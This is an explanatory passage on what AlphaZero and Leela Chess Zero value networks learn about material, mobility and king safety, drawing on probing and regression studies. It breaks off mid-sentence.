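# Material and mobility concepts in neural chess and Go value networks

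## What does a neural chess or Go network value, and what are material and mobility?

AlphaZero is a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned to play chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) at a superhuman level by playing against itself. Its neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, takes in a position and estimates the result of the game. Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source recreation of AlphaZero for chess. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*, a co-author of the rival program Stockfish started the project, and contributors' computers play the training games.

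Both programs learn from the results of games, without being told that a queen is worth more than a pawn or that it helps to have many moves to choose from. Researchers have nevertheless found that the networks' internal activity contains quantities close to a chess player's ideas of material, mobility and king safety. The programs also readily sacrifice pieces in games that they go on to win, so it is unclear how much a piece by itself adds to the network's estimate and how much depends on the rest of the board.

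### The two games

Chess players take turns moving on a board of 64 squares. Each side begins with a king, a queen, two rooks, two bishops, two knights and eight pawns. A piece that lands on an enemy piece captures it, removing it for the rest of the game. A player wins by checkmate, which means attacking the enemy king so that it cannot escape. Many games end in a draw, for instance when the same position comes up three times. The number of pieces left does not decide the result, so a player who has lost the queen and both rooks still wins if the next move gives checkmate.

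Material is the pieces a side has. Players usually count it in pawns, with a knight or bishop at about 3, a rook at 5 and a queen at 9. The king has no number because losing it ends the game. A side with more material can usually attack more squares and come out ahead in exchanges, and it may eventually get a pawn to the far edge of the board, where the pawn turns into a queen.

Mobility is the number of squares or moves available to a side's pieces. A bishop shut in behind its own pawns still counts as 3 points of material, but it has almost no mobility. There is no agreed way to score mobility. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) treat it as whatever number a programmer's formula assigns when comparing the two sides' freedom of movement, so any finding about mobility is specific to the formula used.

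King safety is a score for how well the king is protected from attack. Most players castle early, using a special move that takes the king towards a corner, usually behind a row of pawns. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) had AlphaZero learn a version of chess without castling and discussed what to expect from it. Exposed kings might invite more attacks, but a player whose own king is exposed also has a reason to hold back, because a counterattack could come first. The value of an exposed enemy king therefore depends on how safe one's own king is.

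A sacrifice gives up material without immediately winning it back, and compensation is what the player gets for it. Suppose White gives a knight for two of the pawns in front of Black's king. By the usual count White is now one pawn behind, and the compensation is the attack. Players have to judge whether the attack is worth the lost material. McGrath and colleagues showed former world champion Vladimir Kramnik games between copies of AlphaZero from different points in its training. He noticed that the later copy sometimes accepted the earlier one's sacrifices, defended well and won with the extra material.

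In Go, players place black and white stones on the crossing points of a grid, usually 19 by 19, and the stones do not move afterwards. A connected group is removed from the board when it has no empty point (a "liberty") next to it. The player who holds more of the board at the end wins, counting both stones and the empty territory they enclose. AlphaZero's training records only who won, so a one-point win and a fifty-point win count the same. Go has no equivalent of the chess table of piece values. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on learning programs for games, notes that no scientist wrote successful rules of thumb for Go, so programs had to learn from games.

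### How the network learns

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a single network with two outputs, or "heads". For a position s it computes

(p, v) = f(s).

The value head gives v, a number between −1 and +1 that estimates the result for the player to move. The policy head gives p, a probability for every legal move, as a first guess before any lookahead.

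Training starts with random parameters, so the moves in the first games make little sense. Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search of 800 simulations. Each simulation follows one line of play forward from the current position. The program favours moves that have had few visits, that the policy head rates as probable, and that have led to good values in earlier simulations. When the line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program includes that value in the average for every move along the line. After 800 simulations, most of the visits have gone to the moves that the search evaluated best, and the program uses the visit counts to pick its move.

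When the game ends, the rules of chess settle the result z: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. The program then adjusts the parameters θ so as to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²,

where the sum runs over the moves a, and π(a) is the share of the search's visits that went to move a. The first term pulls the value output towards the actual result. The second pulls the policy output towards the move choices of the search, which are somewhat better than the network's first guesses because the search has looked ahead. The third keeps the parameters small. The improved network then plays the next games, and so on round the loop. Silver and colleagues ran it for 700,000 training steps and 44 million games in chess, which took nine hours on several thousand specialised processors.

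The first term is a squared error, and the mean minimizes average squared error, so the best possible v for a position is the average result of games that pass through it. If the player to move wins half of those games, draws 30% and loses 20%, the network should output 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

No term in the formula rewards a capture, an extra piece or a free move. A queen can raise v only because sides with an extra queen tend to win. Silver and colleagues report that the only knowledge of the games they supplied was the rules, the grid shape of the board, a cap on game length and the typical number of legal moves. The last item is one fixed figure per game, used only to set how much random variation the search adds to its move choices, so it doesn't measure mobility in a given position. The network receives the location of every piece, with a separate input layer for each type, so it can easily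 work out how many queens are on the board, but it has to learn what a queen is worth.

The network's own value estimates affect its training signal in one way, through resignation. In the runs that McGrath and colleagues studied, the program played only 20% of its training games to the end. In the others, a side resigned once the value output implied an expected score of 5% or less. If a half-trained network wrongly evaluated some loss of material as hopeless, only the games played to the end could correct the error.

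Leela keeps this loop with some changes. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of one Leela network, gives the same two training targets, visit counts for the policy head and the final outcome for the value head. But since July 2019, Leela's value heads have given separate probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss, according to the project's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020). The value v is the win probability minus the loss probability. The project's sample output is 39.5% win, 32.4% draw and 28.1% loss, which makes v about 0.11. Haque (2021) describes another addition, an output that predicts how many moves remain in the game.

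Some networks of this family also learn from a second value target, q, which is the search's average value for the position. Cyanogenoid (2018), in *Understanding Training against Q as Knowledge Distillation*, discusses using q in place of z, and the networks in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) have outputs for both. The value head in these networks therefore doesn't learn only from results, but I think this is a small exception, because q is built from earlier value outputs and the results of lines that reach the end of the game, so it adds no reward for material. Training on q can, however, pass an older network's mistakes on to a newer one. So can the method in *Chessformer* (2026), which skips self-play and trains new networks on games that an earlier Leela network had already played.

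### Evaluations written by hand

In older chess programs people put the prices on things. Silver and colleagues describe the evaluation function of Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, as a long list of hand-written features: point values for the pieces, mobility, king safety, pawn structure and a good many more. Each feature φᵢ has a weight wᵢ, which the developers set partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning, and the evaluation of a position is the weighted sum

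w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + w₃φ₃(s) + …

Anyone can open a conventional chess program and see what value it assigns to a knight. ChessBase, a chess software publisher, explained that AlphaZero instead takes in a position and outputs a number, with no stated steps in between.

Stockfish uses different piece values in the middle of the game and near its end, and McGrath and colleagues point out that its material score includes terms that depend on the position as well as a count of pieces. The formula is meant only for quiet positions, with no captures or checks pending. A search through millions of positions handles the others, and it can choose a queen sacrifice that leads to forced mate.

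McGrath and colleagues also use Stockfish 8's component scores to define chess concepts. A concept here is a fixed function that assigns a number to a position. Their mobility score, for example, is White's mobility minus Black's, calculated with Stockfish's formula and adjusted for the stage of the game.

In several games against Stockfish, AlphaZero sacrificed pieces for a long-term advantage. In the journal version of their work, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver and colleagues took this to suggest "a more fluid, context-dependent positional evaluation" than rule-based evaluation. They inferred this from AlphaZero's moves, and checking the inference requires defining "context-dependent".

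### Context-free and context-dependent value

The scale comes first, because the value output has a ceiling. McGrath and colleagues note that the last operation in AlphaZero's value head is the function tanh, which squashes any number into the range from −1 to +1. The raw score undoes it:

u = atanh(v) = ½ ln((1 + v)/(1 − v)).

An advantage that adds 0.5 to the raw score u lifts v from 0 to 0.46 in a level position, but only from 0.964 to 0.987 if the side already has a raw score of 2. The second gain is smaller only because v cannot go above 1, so someone who measured on v would wrongly conclude that the advantage had lost nearly all its worth. The raw score is also where the network itself does its adding. In the older single-number design described in Leela Chess Zero's *Neural network topology*, the final step before tanh computes u as a weighted sum of 128 internal numbers.

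The correction is imperfect because of draws. The Leela developers remark that a first extra pawn leaves a position quite holdable for the other side, a second usually decides the game, and an eleventh changes nothing. The ceiling explains why the eleventh pawn adds nothing, but not why the second should matter more than the first, since tanh is steepest at zero. A small advantage in chess often ends in a draw, and for that reason alone the raw score will show some dependence on context. In Leela's newer heads, no single internal number equals u, so one has to calculate it from the three probabilities.

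Now take a feature, say an extra knight, and write C for everything else about the position. The effect of the feature is the difference it makes to the raw score:

Δ(C) = u(with the feature, C) − u(without it, C) = a + d(C).

Here a is the feature's average effect over a stated collection of positions, and d(C) is the departure from that average in the current position. The feature's context-free value is a, which stays the same whatever else is on the board, and its context-dependent value is d(C). A feature can have either or both. If d is zero everywhere, a describes the feature's effect completely. If a is zero but d is not, the feature helps in some positions and harms in others, so its value depends entirely on the position.

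Suppose an extra pawn adds 0.3 to the raw score when its owner's king is safe and 0.05 when that king is under attack. If half the positions in the collection are of each kind, the context-free value is the average, 0.175, and the context adds or subtracts 0.125. If nine positions in ten have a safe king, the context-free value is 0.275, even though the network is the same. So a figure for a pawn's value in a network means little unless one knows which positions were averaged.

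Holding everything else fixed is also harder than it looks in the formula. Removing a queen reduces her side's mobility along with its material, and may make the enemy king safer. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that many of their concepts are entangled in this way. The division of credit between material and mobility is therefore partly the analyst's choice.

Under these definitions, a network can favor a sacrifice even if it gives every piece a fixed value. Suppose that a pawn always adds exactly 0.3 to the raw score, a knight always adds as much as three pawns, and a certain kind of attack always adds 1.2. Giving up a knight for that attack lowers the score by 0.9 and raises it by 1.2, which is a net gain. A sacrifice is therefore not enough to show that a pawn's value depends on context, which would require the 0.3 itself to change from one position to another.

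## Which human chess concepts can be read from the networks' activations?

It helps to know whether a network computes anything like material or mobility before asking how much a piece contributes to its value output. McGrath and colleagues searched AlphaZero's network for these and about 200 other concepts. The network has 20 layers between its input and its two heads. Each layer turns the position into 16,384 numbers, called activations, with 256 for each of the 64 squares. Training doesn't label these numbers, so the researchers tested whether a simple calculation on them would reproduce a chess concept.

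### How a linear probe works

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to predict a concept, such as Stockfish 8's mobility score. If z stands for the activations at one layer, the prediction is

ĉ = w·z + b,

where w holds the weights and b is a constant. McGrath and colleagues took 100,000 human games from the ChessBase archive, removed duplicate positions, and sampled 100,000 positions for fitting the probes, with 30,000 more for tuning and another 30,000 for testing. For each numerical concept they chose w and b to minimise

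average of (ĉ − c)² + λ(‖w‖₁ + |b|),

where c is the concept's true value and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the weights, ignoring their signs. The number λ sets how heavily large weights count against the probe. This penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero, which makes the probe "sparse". The researchers wanted a weak probe, because a powerful one could work out the concept by itself, and its success would then say little about the network.

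They fitted a separate probe for every concept, at every layer and at many stages of training, and scored each one on the test positions:

r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²,

where c̄ is the concept's average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. At 0.75 the typical error is half as large as the concept's own spread. For yes-or-no concepts, such as whether a side can capture the enemy queen, they used accuracy, rescaled so that guessing scores 0. A grid of these scores by layer and training step makes a "what-when-where plot": what the network has learned, when in training, and where in its layers.

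Two controls help to interpret the scores. The first fits the same probe to the raw input. The input already contains the whole position, so the network cannot add information about material or mobility. It can only put that information into a form that a simple calculation can use, and a higher probe score on a layer than on the input shows that the layer has done this. The second control trains the probe to predict random numbers instead of the concept. If the probe could predict those, it would be flexible enough to fit arbitrary values, and its success on mobility would not be evidence that the network represents mobility.

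### Material, mobility and king safety in AlphaZero

Probes for Stockfish 8's total evaluation reach an r² above 0.75 after 10 layers, from 64,000 training steps onwards (the full run lasted a million). The r² is very low early in training, starts to climb substantially after 16,000 steps and levels off at 128,000. A second training run from a different random start gave similar plots. AlphaZero was trained without Stockfish's evaluation or human games, so the agreement must come from the game itself.

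However, a probe's accuracy on the total evaluation is weaker evidence about the individual components. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, measured how much each component contributes to the variation in Stockfish 14.1's handwritten evaluation. Material accounted for 57%, king safety for about 9% and mobility for under 4%. If Stockfish 8 is similar, a probe could predict its total quite well and miss mobility altogether.

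McGrath and colleagues also probed mobility and king safety separately and plotted the results. The mobility score depends on how many squares a side's pieces attack. The king safety score combines the number and type of pieces attacking squares near the king with the state of its pawn shelter. At around 32,000 training steps, many of the more complex concepts start to become decodable, and mobility and king safety begin to help predict the value output.

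Some evidence about mobility doesn't rely on Stockfish's formula. McGrath and colleagues broke each layer's activations down into 36 recurring patterns, using a method that was not given any chess concepts. One pattern in the first layer marks diagonal moves of up to three squares. Longer moves appear only in deeper layers, because each computation step passes information only between neighbouring squares. A pattern in the third layer counts how many enemy pieces can move to each square. A mobility score is built from this kind of information, but the researchers checked the patterns by eye and could not interpret most of those in the later layers.

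Stockfish's threats score was relatively hard to decode, but the probes did well on specific threats, such as whether a side can capture the enemy queen or whether the opponent threatens mate in one move. Stockfish's score reflects both whether a threat exists and how much it is worth. McGrath and colleagues therefore suggest that the network may detect the same threats but value them differently, or may store them in a way that a sparse linear probe cannot pick up.

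The probes could predict one side's material, counted at the standard piece values, from any layer, from the raw input, and even from an untrained network. But they could predict the difference between the two sides' material only after training. This seems strange because the difference is an equally simple sum, with the player's pieces added and the opponent's subtracted.

The penalty on weights explains why a sparse probe can estimate one side's piece count from the raw input more easily than the difference between the two sides. Computing the difference exactly takes a weight for each kind of piece on each square where it can stand, about 600 in all, and the penalty keeps a sparse probe from using that many. One side's count is easier to approximate with a few weights, probably because it falls steadily during a game and can be estimated from a few signs of how far the game has gone.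 The difference is harder to approximate because it stays near zero in most games and a capture anywhere on the board can change it. A sparse probe can decode it only if the network has already gathered it into a small number of activations. McGrath and colleagues found that the trained network does this, since the difference becomes easier to decode with depth. This is better evidence that the network has learned material balance than any score for piece counts could be.

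### Why some concepts fade in the late layers

In well-trained networks, Stockfish's scores for threats, middle-game material, and imbalance are easiest to decode at an early layer and become much harder to decode at later ones. The imbalance score adjusts for combinations of pieces, for example by adding a bonus for having both bishops. The value head uses only the last layer, so one might have expected anything important to a position's value to be clearest there.

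A linear probe reads the summed material score less well in later layers, though the network still represents the individual pieces. Its policy head needs their locations to find legal moves, and McGrath and colleagues followed one activation that responds to opposing central pawns from the first layer to the twentieth. They propose that the network uses the score in an intermediate step and then discards it, or that later layers store it in a more complex form that the probe cannot read.

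Material can fade from a network's last layer even if the network gives each piece a fixed value. Suppose the raw score is material plus attack, with every pawn worth 0.3 in every position. The last layer then only has to encode the sum, and material can't be recovered from the sum alone, since a high total might come from an extra rook or from a strong attack. So the fading doesn't show that material has merged with the rest of the position and no longer has a fixed value.

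The results for material are also mixed. The simple point difference gets easier to decode with depth, while Stockfish's middle-game material score gets harder, and McGrath and colleagues do not reconcile the two. The reason may be that part of Stockfish's score depends on where each piece stands, according to Pálsson and Björnsson. The late layers may lose these location bonuses but keep the balance of pieces, which would still give the value head a usable material count.

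Where a network appears to compute something can also depend on the test conditions. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) studied Maia-3, an eight-layer network that imitates human players and takes a skill rating as part of its input. Litman switched off its attention heads, the units that carry information between squares, one at a time and measured how much each mattered. Raising the rating from 700 to 2500, with the weights unchanged, moved the average depth of the heads involved in knight forks by 0.88 of a layer. AlphaZero has no skill setting, but the result is a reason not to assume that a network always computes a concept in the same layers.

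### The positions where the probe was most wrong

McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the layer 10 probe of the fully trained network made its largest errors in predicting Stockfish's total score. These were the worst 0.05% of the test set, or about 15 positions. In 12 of them the probe's prediction was better for White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen.

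Many of these positions came from the middle of a queen exchange. Suppose Black has just taken White's queen and White can take back. White is nine points behind in material, but the next move will restore the balance. Stockfish resolves such exchanges in its search, but AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through one, so it matters more that its network accounts for the recapture.

Although the researchers had fitted the probe to reproduce Stockfish's score, its output still shifted towards the material balance that would follow the capture. The activations at layer 10 therefore seem to give less weight to a queen that is about to be captured, so her contribution depends on the rest of the board. This dependence is short-term and settled by the next move, unlike that in a long-term sacrifice for an attack. McGrath and colleagues think the case is probably exceptional, although they did not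 search for it and found it in the first combination of concept, layer and training stage that they tried.

### Stockfish's neural network

Since version 12, Stockfish has been able to evaluate positions with a small neural network called NNUE (for "efficiently updatable neural network") instead of the handwritten formula. Pálsson and Björnsson probed this network using 100,000 positions from a Leela data set. They used a milder penalty that shrinks the probes' weights without forcing them to zero, so a probe could draw on many activations. They compared only the network's input and first hidden layer because the later layers compress the information heavily and vary with the number of pieces left.

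Every concept tested was easier to decode after the first layer than from the input. Material was well represented at every stage of the game, while king safety and threats were generally poorly represented. Scores for threats are therefore low in two very different networks, under two kinds of probe, which makes it more likely that Stockfish's handwritten formula is partly responsible.

A low probe score can mean that the network does not represent a concept, or that it represents a better version than the one the researchers wrote down. Pálsson and Björnsson have direct evidence of the second possibility for king safety. They studied by hand positions where the handwritten evaluation and the neural network favoured opposite sides. The handwritten formula often exaggerated the danger when a rook or queen could immediately attack the king, while the network's evaluation of the attack was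 more realistic. They concluded that the network evaluates king safety in a different and better way.

### Leela's networks and sparse features

Other researchers have applied the method to open networks. *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023) tried to replicate McGrath and colleagues' results on Leela networks, using probes that test whether a concept is present. *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (2022) applied such probes to chess on smaller boards. Because no human games exist for those variants, the positions came from games between versions of the networks from different stages of training, with 250,000 examples and 250,000 counterexamples of each concept.

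All these probes can find only concepts that someone has thought to define. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied a recent Leela network, BT4, without choosing concepts in advance. For each of the network's components, they trained a substitute that imitates the component's output using a large set of possible "features", only a few of which may be active at a time. They then looked at the squares where a feature was most active, guessed what it marked, wrote the guess as a rule and tested it.

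In the table, precision is the share of a feature's activity that fits the rule, and recall is the share of cases fitting the rule in which the feature was active.

| What the feature marks, according to Lin and colleagues | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy knight | 100% | 100% |
| One of the player's own pawns | 100% | 100% |
| Squares that the player's knight can reach | 100% | 61.3% |
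| Squares that the player's bishop can reach | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| An enemy piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| An exchange of queens | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| A square where the enemy queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| Every square, when the predicted value is above 0.8 | 89.9% | 41.6% |

Lin and colleagues attribute much of the low recall to splitting, where a feature may cover only some of the cases that a broad human rule groups together. Three chess players rated how consistently each feature responded to one kind of thing, on a scale from 1 to 5. One family of features averaged 4.15, compared with 2.05 for the network's individual neurons.

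Lin and colleagues have shown features for the pieces and the squares they can reach, which are the parts needed to count material and mobility. Their published selection contains no feature for either total, but it is not a full inventory, and a total could also be spread over many features. Leela's network does have a single feature for the overall evaluation of a position. It appears late in the network's layers and becomes active across the whole board when the player to move is close to winning.

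### Representing a concept and using it

A network might contain a concept that plays no part in its decisions. Lovering, Forde and colleagues examined this possibility in the game Hex in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022). In Hex, two players take turns filling cells, and each tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. One basic concept is the bridge, a pair of pieces that can be connected through either of two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player fills the other.

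Lovering and colleagues probed an AlphaZero-style Hex network for nine concepts. As a control, they rearranged the board's cells in the same way every time, which preserves the information but destroys the patterns that matter in Hex. Some concepts along the board's edge were easy to decode, but they were nearly as easy to decode from the scrambled boards, perhaps because they can occur in only a few places. Accuracy alone would therefore have overstated how well the network represented them.

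They also built test positions in which the program wins only if it uses the concept, for instance by completing a threatened bridge. By the end of training, it passed these tests for every pattern that helps connect pieces. It did less well with "dead" cells, which cannot affect the result no matter who fills them, and still played in them in 25% of the tests. The probes for dead cells were also weaker.

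Somewhat unexpectedly, the program began to pass the tests before the probes began to improve. Search found the right replies first, and the network learned the concepts later, as training pushed its policy head towards the moves search had chosen. A concept can therefore show in a program's play before a probe can find it in the network, so behaviour alone is a poor guide to what the network represents.

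Lovering and colleagues found that in Hex, concepts that immediately decide the game were clearest in the final layers, and long-term ones in the middle layers. They see the same pattern in chess, where check is clearest in later layers and material imbalance in earlier ones. But their informal sorting of the chess concepts leaves out Stockfish's threats score, which concerns immediate dangers yet peaks in early layers, so the pattern doesn't hold for every concept.

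Neither team claims to have shown cause and effect. Lovering and colleagues did not test whether failing to recognise a pattern leads to failing to use it. McGrath and colleagues write that their probes measure only correlation, and that a probe may be detecting something that merely accompanies the concept. Testing a probe on new positions shows that the two reliably occur together, but not which one the network computes. Familiar arrangements of pieces could be what a probe detects instead of the concept. The network studied in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level but struggles at Chess960, which shuffles the starting places of the pieces, so some of its knowledge seems tied to the usual set-up.

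Sparse probes can also miss information that the network has. McGrath and colleagues imagine a set of activations that are high at the enemy queen's square whenever the queen can be captured. A sparse probe would give weight only to the squares where this happens most often and would miss the rest. The researchers kept the sparsity penalty because an unrestricted probe overfits too easily with 16,384 activations. They add that no r² threshold determines whether a concept is present, and they give more weight to sharp rises in r² between layers or training stages.

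The obvious remedy is to change one concept in a position and see how the output changes, but chess concepts are entangled. If a queen shields its king from a rook, for example, removing the queen also puts the king in check. McGrath and colleagues therefore consider changing the activations directly, though the altered activations may be unlike any the network normally produces, and the later layers may then produce nonsense. Lin and colleagues have since made such changes in Leela's network, and its move probabilities shifted.

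## How well do material, mobility and king safety predict the value output?

A probe can't show whether the value head uses a concept, so McGrath and colleagues also fitted a regression to predict the value head's output from a position's concept scores, without using the activations. They repeated the fit at many points in training to see when each concept began to matter.

### How the value regression works

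Let c be a list of concept scores for a position, such as the difference in pawns and the difference in knights. The prediction is

v̂ = tanh(w·c + b),

where w holds one weight per concept and b is a constant. Since tanh is also the last operation in AlphaZero's value head, the sum inside the brackets predicts the raw score. Each weight is the amount that one unit of a concept adds to that raw score, and it is the same in every position. The model therefore has room for context-free values but none for context-dependent ones.

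McGrath and colleagues fitted the weights on 100,000 positions by minimising the L1 loss, the average of |v̂ − v|. The more common L2 loss, the average of (v̂ − v)², gives large errors far more influence. An error of 1 counts a hundred times as much as an error of 0.1 under L2, but only ten times as much under L1. Large errors are common here because a piece count predicts the value poorly in the middle of an exchange, when a side may be nine points ahead only until the recapture. Under L2, a modest number of such positions could lower the queen's weight substantially.

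As a side effect, the L1 loss fits the typical position instead of the average one. Suppose again that an extra pawn adds 0.3 to the raw score when its owner's king is safe and 0.05 when the king is under attack, and that the king is safe in six positions out of ten. The average effect is 0.2, but an L1 fit on this one feature sets the weight at 0.3 because that is exactly right in most positions. The weight does not reflect the smaller effect in the other four. Sound sacrifices are uncommon in human games, so an L1 fit is likely to mostly ignore them.

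### Piece values

McGrath and colleagues used only piece counts in the first version of the regression. The list c held the differences in pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, each calculated as the count for the player to move minus the opponent's. They kept only positions in which at least one count differed, then divided every weight by the pawn's weight to express it in pawns.

By 128,000 steps, about an eighth of the way through training, the piece weights had come close to the conventional values. The researchers averaged over three training runs from different random starts, so the result does not depend on a single run.

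Consider the knight sacrificed for two pawns. Tomašev and colleagues, who used a similar regression in their work on chess variants, put a knight at 3.05 pawns in ordinary chess. Dividing by the pawn's weight removes the absolute scale, so the example also needs an assumption about the pawn itself. Let one pawn add 0.2 to the raw score. With no other difference between the sides, and b at zero, the side that gave up the knight has

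raw score = 0.2 × (2 × 1 − 1 × 3.05) = −0.21,

v̂ = tanh(−0.21) ≈ −0.21.

If a draw counts as half a win, this corresponds to scoring about 40% of the available points. A side that is a queen (nine pawns) behind would have a value of tanh(−1.8), or about −0.95.

The model gives −0.21 to every position with this imbalance. If the value head outputs +0.10 in one of them, the raw score is also about 0.10, so something other than the piece count has contributed 0.31. That could be an attack with a fixed value of its own, or the missing knight could matter less than usual in this position, perhaps because it had nowhere useful to go. A regression on piece counts can't separate these explanations.

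The piece weights also include the value of whatever usually comes with a piece. A side with an extra queen can normally reach more squares and has better chances of attacking the enemy king. This fit has no separate terms for mobility and king safety, so the queen's weight includes their average contribution. Chess players also count these advantages when they say that a queen is worth nine.

### Piece values in the programs of the 1990s

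In the 1990s, before AlphaZero, several researchers used temporal-difference learning to have programs work out piece values from their own games. This method trains a program to make its successive predictions agree. If the program predicts a result of 0.1 at one move and 0.3 at the next, the earlier prediction was probably too low, so the program adjusts its weights to raise it. At the end of the game, it compares its last prediction with the actual result.

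A parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far back each correction reaches. Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver (2001) explain in *Learning To Play Chess Using Temporal Differences* that λ = 0 moves each prediction towards the next one, while λ = 1 moves it towards the final result. AlphaZero also trains its value head towards the final result.

Beal and Smith (1997) applied the method to the relative values of the chess pieces. Their program evaluated only material, and it learned by playing itself, with some random moves. According to Baxter and colleagues, the weights reached sensible values in about 2,000 games. In matches, the learned values did at least as well as those in elementary chess books.

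In *Temporal Difference Learning in Complex Domains*, Smith (1999) extended the work to shogi, which has no standard table of piece values. Smith also reports that the chess program failed to learn piece values from entirely random play. A queen is a good predictor of victory only if the player can use it. AlphaZero's first games are also nearly random, so material can become a strong predictor only after the program has learned to use its pieces.

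In a 1998 discussion quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Temporal Difference Learning*, Beal said that the pieces settled into a consistent order of value after around 500 games of self-play, although the individual numbers kept moving erratically. Values for a piece on a particular square could take a lot longer to settle. So these programs too learned roughly what a piece is worth on average before they learned how its worth varies, though here it varied only with the piece's square.

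KnightCap, the program built by Baxter and colleagues, started with piece values of 1 for a pawn, 4 for a knight or bishop, 6 for a rook and 12 for a queen, so it did not discover the conventional values independently. All its other weights started at zero, which gives some idea of how well a program can play when it evaluates only material. With only those values and a search, KnightCap reached a rating of about 1650 on an internet chess server, the level of a fair club player. It made no short-term tactical errors, but the researchers called it "positionally completely ignorant".

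Once KnightCap started learning, its rating rose 500 points within about 300 games, to 2150, comparable with a human master. It was adjusting its piece values along with its other weights, so the positional features may not account for the whole gain. They probably account for most of it, since the piece values were reasonable from the start.

These results differ from AlphaZero's in two important ways. In KnightCap and in Beal and Smith's program, the weighted sum was the evaluation itself, so the full set of weights described exactly how the program scored a position. For AlphaZero, the weighted sum is an approximation fitted to the network's value output, and the network may value a knight in a more complicated way that averages out to about three pawns. KnightCap also learned from the position at the end of the best line its search had found, where most exchanges are over. McGrath and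 colleagues used positions as they occurred in human games, including ones halfway through an exchange.

Even so, textbooks, small programs with a few weights and a network with millions of parameters all give similar ratios between piece values. Mini (2022), in *[ASoT] Natural abstractions and AlphaZero* connects the AlphaZero result with the natural abstractions hypothesis, the idea that very different learners tend to form the same concepts. The piece values are rather weak support for this hypothesis. The researchers chose the five piece types as the regression's terms, so it was bound to return five weights, and only the ratios between them come from the network. The probes are better evidence that the network has a concept of material.

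### Six concepts over the course of training

In the second version of the regression, McGrath and colleagues replaced the piece counts with six of Stockfish 8's scores: material, imbalance, mobility, king safety, threats and space. Space is, roughly, the safe room a side has behind its pawns. The scores have different ranges, so the researchers divided each by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies between positions. A mobility weight of 0.4 would mean that a lead of one standard deviation in mobility adds 0.4 to a side's raw score if the other five scores stay the same.

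At the start of training, none of the six weights differs reliably from zero. McGrath and colleagues found that the weights for material and space became reliably different from zero first, at 2,000 steps, and that those for king safety, threats and mobility did so only after 8,000.

The weights of king safety, threats and mobility grow substantially only from 32,000 training steps, though they may be distinguishable from zero long before then. The researchers interpret the results to mean that the network learns most of the importance of material between 10,000 and 30,000 steps and refines it afterwards.

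Material may predict the value output earlier in training than king safety does partly because the value head learns from games played at the network's current strength. An extra rook helps even a poor player, who needs only to avoid losing it again, while an exposed enemy king helps only a player who can attack. King safety may therefore predict few results while the program plays badly, which would give the network little to learn from. Alternatively, king safety may already have affected results before the network could compute it. McGrath and colleagues found that the weights rose at about the same time as the probe scores for the same concepts, which fits both explanations.

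The program's choice of opening moves also changed at about this time. For the first 25,000 steps, the policy head gave all first moves roughly equal probability. It then quickly shifted towards the two most popular among human players, which advance the king's or queen's pawn two squares. Black's four most common replies to the king's pawn advance started with a combined probability of 20%, as expected for four moves out of twenty, and rose to 80% by 60,000 steps. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network had to learn the basics of material and mobility before it could recognise good openings. No first move captures anything, so a value output based on material alone would give little reason to prefer one over another. A central pawn move, however, immediately increases mobility by freeing a bishop.

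In *How AlphaZero Learns Chess*, Doggers reports that the plotted weight of material rises early in training, levels off and then declines, while mobility and king safety become more important. This decline does not establish that a mature network relies less on material than a half-trained one, because material and mobility are correlated.

Suppose that material and mobility are measured in standard deviations, and that the raw score is 0.5 × material early in training and 0.4 × material + 0.2 × mobility later. The weight of material has fallen by a fifth. But if the correlation between the two is 0.5, a side that is one standard deviation ahead in material is on average half a standard deviation ahead in mobility. Its average raw score in the later network is therefore still 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5, although 0.1 of that now comes from the mobility term of the regression.

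The same problem arises in using the six weights to estimate how much a sacrifice lowers the raw score. Giving up a knight reduces both material and mobility, since the player loses the knight's moves too. If the lost material lowers the raw score by 0.45 and the lost mobility lowers it by another 0.15, the total drop is 0.60, and the material weight alone would understate it by a quarter. McGrath and colleagues don't report how strongly material and mobility are correlated in their positions, so nobody can make this correction for AlphaZero from the published weights.

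The imbalance result is more directly relevant to context, because Stockfish's imbalance score is the only one of the six designed to change a piece's worth according to which other pieces are on the board. McGrath and colleagues found that it received a very small weight at 32,000 steps, which soon returned to about zero, consistent with its fading from the late layers. So Stockfish's adjustments for combinations of pieces do not help predict AlphaZero's value output once the other five scores are in the model. The network could still adjust piece values in other ways, for instance by giving a bishop pair more value than Stockfish's formula does, or extra value only in open positions.

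### How much of the value output do the concepts explain?

McGrath and colleagues write that Stockfish's material score is "strongly indicative" of AlphaZero's value assessment. They report the weights, but these don't measure how closely v̂ matches v, and the text of their journal article gives no r² or other measure of fit.

To see why, suppose that material, in standard deviations, has a weight of 0.6, and that everything else the network takes into account adds an independent amount with standard deviation σ. The share of the variation in the raw score that material explains is

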